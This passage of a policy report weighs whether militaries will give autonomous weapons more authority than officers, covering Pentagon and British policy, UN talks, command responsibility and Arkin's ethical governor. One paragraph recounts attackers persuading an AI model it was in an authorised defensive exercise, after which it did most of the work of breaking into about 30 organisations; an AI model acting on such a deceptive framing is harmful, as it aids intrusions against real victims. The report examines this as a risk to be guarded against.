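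Swarms would also create far too many decisions for officers to approve one by one. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from the RAND work in which 950 cheap drones beat 300 autonomous fighters with a nine-to-one kill ratio. The calculation uses a model from the First World War, presumably Lanchester's square law, which multiplies a force's quality by the square of its numbers. The drones score 950², or 902,500, against 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the fighters. An army that believed this would buy large numbers of machines and let them divide up targets without asking an officer.

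So machines might well get more authority than captains to decide who attacks which target within an approved group. This exception is narrow and doesn't extend to adding targets to the group or following them across a border.

### When the machine is the better judge

Armed forces might also come to trust machines more than officers. NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI, expected autonomous weapons to become faster than humans and better at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, and thought that well-designed ones could reduce civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues point out that robots aren't affected by adrenaline or the desire to avenge dead friends.

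Edwards supports the comparison's unflattering account of human troops with a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office, which surveyed American soldiers and marines. About 17% thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. More than 40% would allow torture if it saved a comrade's life. Only 40% of marines and 55% of soldiers said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

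These figures are a good reason to value a machine that follows its rules, but they do little to justify giving it wider ones. An army that found a robot never fired without permission would know that the robot stays within its authority, but not whether it should be allowed to decide to start firing into another country. The figures also come from a survey of troops in general, while the argument compares machines with commanders.

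Even if a machine did judge better than officers, an army would need a way to find out. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the term "tolerance level" for how reliable an engineered system has to be, given its benefits, the consequences of failure and who bears them. For a bridge, the level might include a maximum load of five tonnes. For some products, a single case is little evidence of whether the level is met. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug is within its tolerance, so regulators need results from a large number of patients.

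To be 95% confident that a weapon choosing its own targets will make a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 tries, an army would need about 3,000 independent tests in which the weapon never makes that mistake. An army could run that many tests on telling a tank from a tractor, but not on judging whether a strike will bring a neighbouring country into the war, because nobody has 3,000 comparable cases. AI Frontiers makes the same point about nuclear war, since no data exist from which a machine could learn to fight one.

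Evidence of good judgement would therefore build up faster for decisions that captains already make alone than for those they have to refer to their superiors. Edwards expected robots to be a poor choice for high-level decisions in novel situations. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that expectation may not last, but there would still be few such situations to test the machines on, however good they were.

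Armies also attach authority to a post more than to a person. A brilliant captain doesn't get to approve a general's strikes. The army may promote the captain, but even a general has to ask the secretary of defense for some permissions. A machine that proved itself could be promoted in the same way, much as a learner driver, in one of Simpson and Müller's comparisons, passes a test and no longer needs someone in the passenger seat. The machine would then be doing a more senior job and should be compared with more senior officers. It would still get no more authority than an officer in the same position, but that position might be much more powerful than the machine's previous one.

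A machine that judges better on average may also be easier to deceive. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. People can be deceived too, but they don't all fall for the same trick at once. An enemy who finds a sentence or image that fools one copy of a program may fool every copy. That is a good reason to give the program less authority than an officer with a worse average record.

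An officer's judgement sometimes matters most when it goes against the procedure for referring decisions to superiors. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the alert up as a confirmed strike. He refused because he thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles or more. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Petrov later said that nobody would have objected if he had sent the report.

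A machine that referred everything it was supposed to refer would have sent it. So having to ask isn't always the safe option, though this doesn't undermine the forecast that machines will have to ask. Armed forces therefore have another reason to hesitate before treating a machine as a direct replacement for an officer with the same formal authority.

### When rivals loosen their limits

The argument assumes that armed forces choose how much authority a machine gets, but an army that is at war, or fears one, makes that choice under pressure from its enemy. Infobae's commentary predicts that armies will certainly let AI make and carry out some military decisions, because armies that don't use AI will lose to armies that do. According to CNAS (2026), the US defence department believes it must have the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors.

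Two rival armies might both prefer that the machines on both sides have to ask permission. But if only one side's machines ask, that side may lose the fight while it waits for an answer. Each side then has a reason to loosen its limits first, even if both regret it.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, and that this is already happening in the commercial sector. In another chapter, Vaynman and Volpe explain that a treaty would be hard to police because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Checking how much authority a rival gives its machines would presumably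 be harder still, because two identical drones can have different orders.

At least one army appears to have loosened its limits already. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026. The drones were completely beyond their operators' control, so whoever sent them had accepted that nobody could call them off. Their developers had trained them to look for fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter, killing them all.

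The usual reply is that rulers like power too much to give it away. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand over consequential decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making, though published requests can't rule out secret projects. The reply is convincing for the gravest decisions, but leaders who guard their control of nuclear weapons may care much less about who approves an attack on a truck.

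Military rivalry mostly puts pressure on small decisions. Armies want AI to help them find and hit moving targets quickly. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers, and saving a minute on each was much more useful than saving a minute on the decision to go to war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an Air University article, also predicts that political leaders will keep making strategic decisions even if the US military integrates such weapons at every level of command. Competition should therefore push armies to give machines about as much authority as junior officers have, with much less pressure to give them more.

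Simpson and Müller also answer the claim that rivals will build such weapons anyway by pointing to the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, in which many countries agreed to give up anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the example is weaker now that several countries bordering Russia have left. States seem to have kept the promise most easily when they didn't expect an invasion.

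A better defence is that rivalry loosens the limits on people too, as the war with Iran did for American commanders in the Persian Gulf. An army that relaxes its rules equally for officers and machines hasn't given the machines more authority than the officers. Rivalry defeats the argument only if it leads armies to relax the rules for machines further or faster than the rules for officers, for instance because a human approver can't keep up.

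Armies might also, without choosing to, give machines more authority than officers have. Oktenli describes a machine that acts by default while a person watches. If it finishes before the person can react, he writes, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". The machine might also take hundreds of small steps, each of them permitted, that add up to something nobody would have approved. On paper, such a machine has no more authority than a lieutenant, but the premise that armed forces choose a machine's authority holds in battle only if somebody can enforce the limits.

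### No more than an officer can still be a lot

The conclusion limits a machine's authority to what an officer has, which in self-defence or under "weapons free" is a great deal. If a government gives its commanders more authority, as Washington did in 2025, the limit for machines rises too. The four premises do not prevent an army from giving a machine all the authority an officer has.

Requiring machines to ask higher command would also give no protection against bad orders. Infobae's commentary warns that bad leaders could set up their systems to put military advantage above all else, and a machine that always deferred to higher command would defer to them too. In a later essay, *On AI Weapons*, Bogosian came to a related view, urging people worried about these weapons to think less about accidents and more about who would control them in a domestic power struggle.

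An army has a limited number of lieutenants, who take years to train and need sleep. But it could post armed vehicles at 300 bridges, each with the permissions a lieutenant would have had there. Although no vehicle would have more authority than a lieutenant, the army would have 300 more places where a vehicle could open fire without a superior's approval.

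## Why armed forces hold authority back from machines

An army that posted armed vehicles at 300 bridges would probably give each one less authority than it gives a lieutenant, at least at first. The argument requires only that armed forces trust machines no more than officers, but armed forces have several reasons to trust machines less. Most of these reasons concern what happens after a mistake, when somebody has to explain it, take the blame and keep it from happening again, and have little to do with how well a machine finds its targets.

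### Answering for a subordinate

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court may convict commanders who failed to prevent or punish war crimes by their troops, even if the commanders never ordered them. In 1946 the US Supreme Court declined to free Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom a military commission had sentenced to death for failing to control troops who killed civilians in the Philippines.

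This is a heavy burden, but commanders have a lot of power over the people they answer for. If a lieutenant fires on a bus, the captain can ask why, and the army can retrain or imprison the lieutenant. Other lieutenants will hear about it and perhaps be more careful, but the threat of a court martial would not deter an autonomous vehicle.

A captain can't question a vehicle in the same way either, although its records may be better than a lieutenant's memory. A log can preserve what the cameras recorded and the label the software gave the bus. It is less likely to show why the software chose that label, because engineers often can't trace a large neural network's output to a reason a person would recognise. A contractor might be able to fix the fault in all 300 vehicles overnight, faster than any army could retrain 300 lieutenants, but the captain at the bridge can do little except switch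 the vehicle off.

The law may be easier on a commander who uses a machine than on one who commands people. Geoffrey Corn (2016) argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* that a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates presupposes that the commander could have influenced them. (This is not the Corn who wrote about the standing rules of engagement.) A commander who deliberately uses a weapon to break the law is guilty. It is much less clear that anyone is guilty if the weapon goes wrong in a way the commander could neither foresee nor prevent, so commanders may fear prosecution least when the machine is most independent.

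Armed forces can close this gap in responsibility by declaring the commander responsible whatever the machine does, and some have. Officers then have a strong motive to limit the machine's authority, because they would be blamed for actions they couldn't control. The officials above them have a weaker motive, because they benefit from a faster weapon and take less of the blame.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 in the morning from an AI system supplied by an ally. The system gives a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to approve the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander did not build or review the system and cannot fully audit it, but is responsible for the strike.

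The article proposes several procedures that units could try. One would require a second officer to approve a strike recommended by an AI system if the expected harm to civilians passed a set threshold or if the recommendation came from an ally's system. Another would have staff flag any recommendation from a recently updated model, which would mean more paperwork and a later review. A human analyst's recommendation might need neither. These are one article's suggestions, but they show how an army could give software less authority than a person without a ban.

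### Trusting a soldier and trusting a weapon

Corn starts from the claim that soldiers are autonomous weapon systems too. They reason for themselves in battle, and no amount of training guarantees that they will obey the law. In Corn's view, armies may still lawfully send them to fight because their commanders set limits on their judgement and train them to stay within those limits. This creates enough confidence, though never certainty, that they will follow the law of war. Corn concludes that a weapon that replaces a soldier's judgement should inspire at least as much confidence as an army would have in its best-trained soldiers.

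Commanders' confidence in a weapon depends as much on the conditions of use as on the weapon itself. Corn compares the anti-personnel mine with Phalanx, neither of which can tell a soldier from a child. A mine lies where anyone may walk, but Phalanx fires at fast, low-flying objects heading for a ship at sea. Nearly all of those are missiles, so commanders can be confident in Phalanx.

Corn thinks that a field commander could do little to shape the judgement that a weapon with broader tasks would need. Basic training gives soldiers only a foundation, and their unit continues the training and teaches them when to hold back as well as when to attack. Corn compares the autonomous weapon to a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat. Unlike the weapon, though, even that soldier starts to absorb the unit's habits on the first day. The commander must take the weapon's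 judgement "on faith".

Corn concludes that the checks have to move from the battlefield to the development of the weapon. Engineers, procurement managers and lawyers would do much of the work that sergeants and captains do for a soldier. The command that wants the weapon would first have to define precisely what effect it should have, how it should produce that effect, and the limits on its use.

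This explains well why armies hesitate, but it is awkward for anyone who wants machines to have less authority than people. Corn's standard is parity, so once testing justified as much confidence in a weapon as in a well-trained soldier, lack of confidence would no longer be a reason to hold authority back from it. Corn opposes a general ban on autonomous weapons for much the same reason. Armies also limit authority for reasons other than doubt that a subordinate will obey the law, as the captain at the border found.

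Corn may also have overstated how little influence commanders have. A commander can usually limit the area a weapon searches, how long it searches, and the kinds of target it may attack. These limits don't shape the weapon's judgement, but they do make the commander's faith in it less blind. Part of the difference between the soldier and the weapon also comes from policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, American rules require new testing if a weapon's software changes through machine learning. The vehicle at the bridge would therefore need new testing if it spent a month learning the habits of local traffic, even though the same experience would make a lieutenant more useful.

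### Outside the tested conditions

The testers have a reason to be strict, because a machine may work perfectly in 1,000 trials and then fail on something that nobody thought to include. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but they often notice that the conditions are unfamiliar, and their superiors know from a lifetime's experience how people go wrong. In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones mistakenly hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO country, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos.

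American policy therefore ties approval of a weapon to particular conditions. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. Officers need no comparable review to keep their commands when, for example, the army moves from a desert to a forest.

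The Pentagon may not always check its AI well in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six of the 10 said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

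Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were still at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. If machines are hard to predict outside tested conditions, an army has a good reason to limit them, but it may not spend enough to find out what the limits should be.

### The law's demands and officers' pride

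The law of war places duties on people, including the duty to weigh harm to civilians. Corn adds that the right to fight has historically depended on belonging to an organisation under responsible command. A machine can't owe a duty or stand trial for neglecting one, so these duties must stay with people.

This is an argument for having a responsible person, but it doesn't establish when that person must decide. An officer could judge at noon that a stretch of desert holds no civilians, and launch a weapon that attacks tanks there at three. The officer has made the judgement that the law requires, and the weapon still selects each tank. The longer the delay and the busier the area, the less reliable that judgement becomes, but the law sets no specific time limit.

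Officers may also want to keep decisions because making them is their profession. Corn expected some reluctance to give them up, especially among military leaders, and suggested that human judgement might seem more important as technology became better at replacing it. Public remarks by officers and officials fit this only partly. A senior American special operations officer said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). But Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister and a former Royal Marines colonel, told the Financial Times that forces need to be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because enemies won't accept the same limits.

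Two remarks can't show what most officers think, and what officers say in public may differ from what they would do in battle. In February 2021 Marc Pelini, an American colonel who worked on requirements for defence against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise every engagement. CSIS points out that no such rule existed. His mistake may be more revealing than the two remarks. The belief may have mattered more than the policy, since an officer who thinks a rule forbids something is unlikely to ask for it.

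### What the Pentagon's directive holds back

The 2023 directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Human judgement here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it by hand.

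The directive reserves certain decisions about autonomous weapons for very senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before it is fielded, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

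Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft are also exempt, as are some weapons that disable equipment without lethal or physical force. Phalanx clearly qualifies for an exemption.

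The vehicle at the bridge might qualify for an exemption while someone was supervising it, if the unit's position counted as a base and the approaching armour as a sudden attack. That supervision ended when the enemy jammed the radio. No exemption would cover an attack on the mortar team, because its members are people. An American unit that wanted the vehicle to attack the armour without supervision, or to attack the mortar team at all, would need a weapon that had passed the senior review for that use.

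The directive makes even four-star combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an autonomous weapon outside the exempted categories without specific approval. This works much like the rules of engagement that send a request for pepper spray to a four-star headquarters, except that here officials in Washington are withholding authority from the general, who might otherwise switch the weapon to a more independent mode.

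The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review for urgent military need, though. Congress has since required notice of any waiver, and an annual report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. Outsiders know very little about how strict the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had gone through the process, officials repeatedly declined to answer. In March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

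A reviewer approves a type of weapon for certain missions and conditions, and the rules of engagement then determine what a unit may do with it on a particular day. The directive requires a weapon to stop or consult its operator when it can't stay within its limits. It also has no rule comparing those limits with an officer's, so an approved weapon could receive narrower or wider limits than a lieutenant.

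### A president's order and a general's manual

NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 order, comes closer to the idea that machines must stay within an officer's limits. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. One of the stated aims is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. The 90 days ran out at the beginning of September, and by early December the Pentagon had published no new version.

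A weapon that respects operational authorities would presumably stay within the authority of the commander who sent it. It could not give itself authority, but the commander could still give it more than a lieutenant has, because that authority would have come properly down the chain of command.

The order also reflects a worry about disobedience by companies, and instructs agencies to make sure that none can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Earlier in the year, the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough, and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon responded with what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls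 unprecedented coercive measures. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has suggested that the clause responds directly to this dispute, according to an analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai.

"Respecting the chain of command" means both that a machine should not fire without its commander's permission and that its manufacturer should not stop it from firing once the commander has given permission. In practice, the administration has fought harder over the manufacturer's power to refuse. It does not object to holding authority back from machines, but it wants officials to decide when to do so. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order promises to preserve clear lines of accountability, which is compatible with nearly any amount of delegation.

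Two months before the order, the Joint Staff had revised its manual on targeting, the process by which American forces decide what to attack. The manual is not classified, but the Pentagon did not publish it, and Bloomberg revealed the changes in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which humans start an action to systems in which AI starts it and humans monitor. It also suggests that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

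If a machine may start an attack unless somebody stops it, the officer's role changes from giving permission to vetoing. A captain with the same authority would announce an attack and carry it out unless the general objected in time. Few rules of engagement give a captain that freedom over decisions reserved for a general. This part of the manual is therefore the clearest official sign that the American military may one day place fewer checks on machines than on officers.

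It is still only a forecast and grants no permission. The same manual warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. An appendix emphasises that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas whatever automated tool they use, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

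When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be true of the AI systems the official had in mind, but the department's policy permits autonomous weapons, so the statement could stop being true without a rule change.

### A four-star command for uncrewed weapons

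On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Nothing in the public descriptions of the command changes who may approve an attack. The "service-like authorities" Hegseth wants for it are meant to speed up the adoption of robots across the armed forces, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed weapons cheaply and in large numbers.

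The command may affect that question indirectly. The military services are due to create career fields for robotics, so some officers' promotions will soon depend on uncrewed weapons. If Corn was right that officers protect the importance of their own judgement, these officers will have a competing interest, and they may become the first large group in the armed forces with a professional reason to argue that their weapons should have wider permissions.

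The Pentagon plans to choose the first commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the headquarters operating at a basic level by October 1. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in Congress was weak. The officials in charge have written that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

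### The Senate's attempt at firmer limits

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules in June 2026, as part of the annual defence bill. The rules would write into law the directive's review and its phrase about appropriate human judgement. Liang notes that the phrase has never been clearly defined, and the committee tried to make it more specific. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Weapons would have to allow people to supervise them and to intervene in or end an attack, and they would need a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would help a commander find out why a weapon fired on something.

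These rules would restrict a machine more than the present directive does. A weapon like Harpy would have trouble meeting them. The rules would mostly govern how long a machine may act without contact and how easily someone can stop it. They could still allow a supervised weapon to attack a very wide range of targets.

The only decision the Senate committee would flatly prohibit an autonomous system or AI from making is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The House committee's version was shorter and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

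### Britain and its allies

British policy is as flexible as American policy but uses different words. Since 2022 the government has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This rules out having no human involvement at all, so *Killing By Code*, from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, is a little unfair in calling it vague to the point of meaninglessness. But a sailor who switches on a missile defence system in the morning is involved, and so is an operator who approves every shot, and the policy doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

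Semafor reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose the targets. Carns, who also spoke to the Financial Times about the issue, said that this position did not contradict existing policy. He may well be right, given the policy's wording. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that the defence readiness minister, Luke Pollard, later told Parliament that human responsibility and accountability must remain in decisions to use force. An army could keep that promise and still let a weapon choose all its own targets.

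NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. The Cove points out that Australia has not adopted any of its allies' standards in published doctrine. It argues that, in practice, Australian commanders working with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. A machine's authority might then depend on which country wrote the software.

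### What states have agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 its members agreed on guiding principles, one of which is that accountability must be ensured, including by operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. This principle places the machine below a person in the chain, but it doesn't specify how far below or how much authority that person may hand over to it.

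Many governments want something stricter. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has avoided. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), 163 states backed a UN resolution in autumn 2026 calling for negotiations on an instrument. At the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, members settled for giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

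The UN conference agreed to "develop" a pact on autonomous weapons because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president expected the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. That could remove some weapons from the discussion, but it isn't meant to settle how an army should divide authority between its officers and the weapons it keeps.

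### What Russia and China reveal

Russia's use of autonomous weapons is easier to observe than its rules for them. Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that Russia is believed to use Lancet drones with an advanced ability to find targets on their own, but that it remains unclear how far people intervene in the final decision. The July attack on Zaporizhzhia also doesn't show whether the drones were launched by a captain following a standing permission or by a general making an exception, a difference that matters a great deal for this report's question.

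The evidence on China is even less direct. Its leaders' wish to direct operations from Beijing suggests that they would control machines tightly, probably more tightly than the American armed forces would, but a preference for central control is not a rule about weapons. An army that mistrusts its officers might also give machines tasks that it would not leave to a captain, because it expects machines to follow instructions.

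### Who sets the ceiling

Suppose an American combatant commander wants drones to search an area of enemy territory for mobile missile launchers and destroy any they find. Pilots flying over the same area have to call an operations centre before each attack. The drones would not, so they would face fewer checks.

No public American policy forbids a commander from giving drones broader permission to attack than pilots. Because the drones would attack without supervision, the commander would need a waiver or a weapon that had passed the senior review for this kind of mission. Military lawyers would examine the plan, and the commander would have to use appropriate care and would answer for the result. The plan would satisfy the Pentagon directive's requirement for human judgement, because a person would have decided how, when, where and why to use the drones. No official would have to compare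 the drones' permissions with the pilots'.

The policies do limit the commander in another way. Commanders can't pass on authority they don't have, so if the secretary of defense has not authorised strikes in the neighbouring country, the commander can't authorise a drone to make one, however reliable it is. A machine can therefore have no more authority than whoever sends it, but that may be far more than the officer whose job it does has. If a captain launches the drone, the captain's authority may be nearly the same as that officer's. If the president sends it, little limits its authority except the law, and the Senate committee's ban on letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon is not currently law.

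## How a machine would refer a decision upward

A commander who sends out a weapon with limited authority needs it to stop at the limit, and often wants it to report what it has found. Lieutenants learn to do this in training, but a weapon does it only if someone has turned the limits into conditions that software can check, given the weapon a way to send a question, and decided what it should do while it waits for an answer.

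### Five checks and a question

Suppose the radio at the bridge is working. Before dark, the unit enters five limits into the vehicle's software (the numbers are only examples). The vehicle may fire only at enemy armoured vehicles, only within 600 metres, only between 20:00 and 06:00, only if the software predicts no civilian casualties, and only if the software is at least 95% confident of the identification. Whenever the cameras find a possible target, the software checks the proposed shot against all five limits.

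At 1:00 an enemy armoured vehicle drives onto the bridge with nobody else nearby, and the software identifies it with 98% confidence. Every check passes, so the cannon fires without anyone approving the shot.

If a check fails, the software can hold, refer the decision to a superior, or abort. Holding makes sense when the check may soon pass. For example, the software may be only 80% confident about a shape at 500 metres but 97% confident at 300, or a bus may drive off the bridge. The vehicle should refer a shot that a superior could lawfully approve but its orders don't cover, such as one at the mortar team on the far bank. It should abort if nobody could lawfully approve the shot, for example because the target turns out to be an armoured ambulance collecting the wounded.

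The vehicle has to send its request to someone with the authority to approve it. If only the battalion commander may add mortar teams to the target list, a message that stops at the company commander's tablet only adds delay. The message should include a picture of the target, the check that failed, the expected harm and an estimate of how long the target will stay there. If no answer comes by a deadline, the vehicle follows a default that someone chose beforehand. For most attacks, the sensible default is to hold fire.

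The vehicle also has to detect things that it may not attack. Software that could find only armour would miss the mortar team and so never refer it to a commander. It would stay within its authority but be a worse sentry than a private with binoculars. An army that wants its machines to refer decisions therefore has to train them to recognise many more targets than it permits them to attack.

### Stop, or ask the operator

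American policy already includes part of this procedure. The directive requires a weapon to break off an engagement or consult its operator if it can't complete the engagement within its limits. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition set only a time limit, and the 2023 edition added geographic area and other limits. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the new edition also softened the standard, because testing now only has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave this way, rather than ensure it.

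In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguished direct control, which depends on a person's input, from indirect control, which depends on trust in the weapon's performance. They found that the 2012 directive was mostly about designing and testing weapons, but they treated this rule as a classic case of direct control. That seems a little generous, since a weapon can satisfy the rule by stopping without asking anyone.

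The rule also applies only to an engagement that the weapon can't complete as intended, so it doesn't require the vehicle at the bridge to report a mortar team it was never sent to attack. Losing the radio link doesn't always trigger the rule either. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, that could keep pursuing a target by themselves after losing the link. The operator had already selected the target, so the drone was still doing what the operator intended.

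When a weapon does refer a decision, the Department of Defense directive requires it to send the decision to its operator, who may be a corporal with no authority to approve the shot. The corporal would then have to pass it up the chain of command in the ordinary way. Most referrals from machines would probably work like this, with people handling every step after the first.

### Arkin's ethical governor

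Engineers have worked on the checking step of the procedure since the 2000s. The roboticist Ron Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor", a separate software module that can block or change an autonomous weapon's attacks to keep them within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The governor is generally considered the first working example of ethical reasoning in a machine, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

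The governor first compares a proposed attack with a set of prohibitions. If the attack violates none of them, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. For the mortar beside the clinic, it might choose a small missile that approaches from the side away from the wards instead of a large bomb.

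The main advantage of this design is certainty. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a program that satisfies a constraint is mathematically guaranteed never to reach the forbidden state. The program can also report which constraint blocked an attack, and the vehicle at the bridge would need to include that in its message. Other researchers have since used model checking, a technique that examines every state a program can reach, to provide guarantees about an autonomous aircraft's plans.

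The guarantee covers the program's reasoning and depends on what the sensors report. If the cameras label a school bus as an armoured vehicle, the governor will evaluate the attack as one on an armoured vehicle and approve it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection to Arkin's design. The rule protecting civilians works only if the robot can already tell them from soldiers.

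Arkin's team also wanted the governor to keep force proportional, but *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concluded that no known governor could judge whether a response was proportional. An attack can be the least harmful one available and still be disproportionate. If the least harmful way to destroy one mortar would kill 12 patients, the attack is very probably still unlawful. An army could replace the judgement with a fixed limit, such as zero expected civilian casualties, and have the machine refer any attack expected to exceed it. The machine would then have less authority than a captain who is allowed to weigh the harm personally.

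Governors also judge actions one at a time, or in short plans. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes keeping a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of how far a machine's behaviour as a whole has strayed from what is acceptable. This addresses Oktenli's worry that small permitted steps could add up to something unacceptable. A weapon could send a question upward when the total exceeded a threshold, even if every step had passed its own checks.

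### Orders written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders set the limits a governor enforces by writing an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

An advance control directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down very fast operations, such as a defence against a cyberattack, and speed up very slow ones, such as a months-long undersea drone patrol, so that people could follow each decision. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the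 directive and keep a record for the commander to read when contact resumed.

Devitt argues only that a justified weapon ought to have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. A commander who signed after being shown only part of the relevant information, because somebody wanted a certain answer, would not be properly responsible for the result. The same principle applies to a patient who consents without knowing the risks.

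The medical precedent isn't very encouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. These documents have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but a lot of evidence suggests they don't improve the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and it is hard to discuss enough of the possibilities beforehand. Devitt replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions and won't change its mind about the agreement. This answers only part of the problem, because a plan can also fail when nobody foresaw the situation, and an enemy will try to create such situations.

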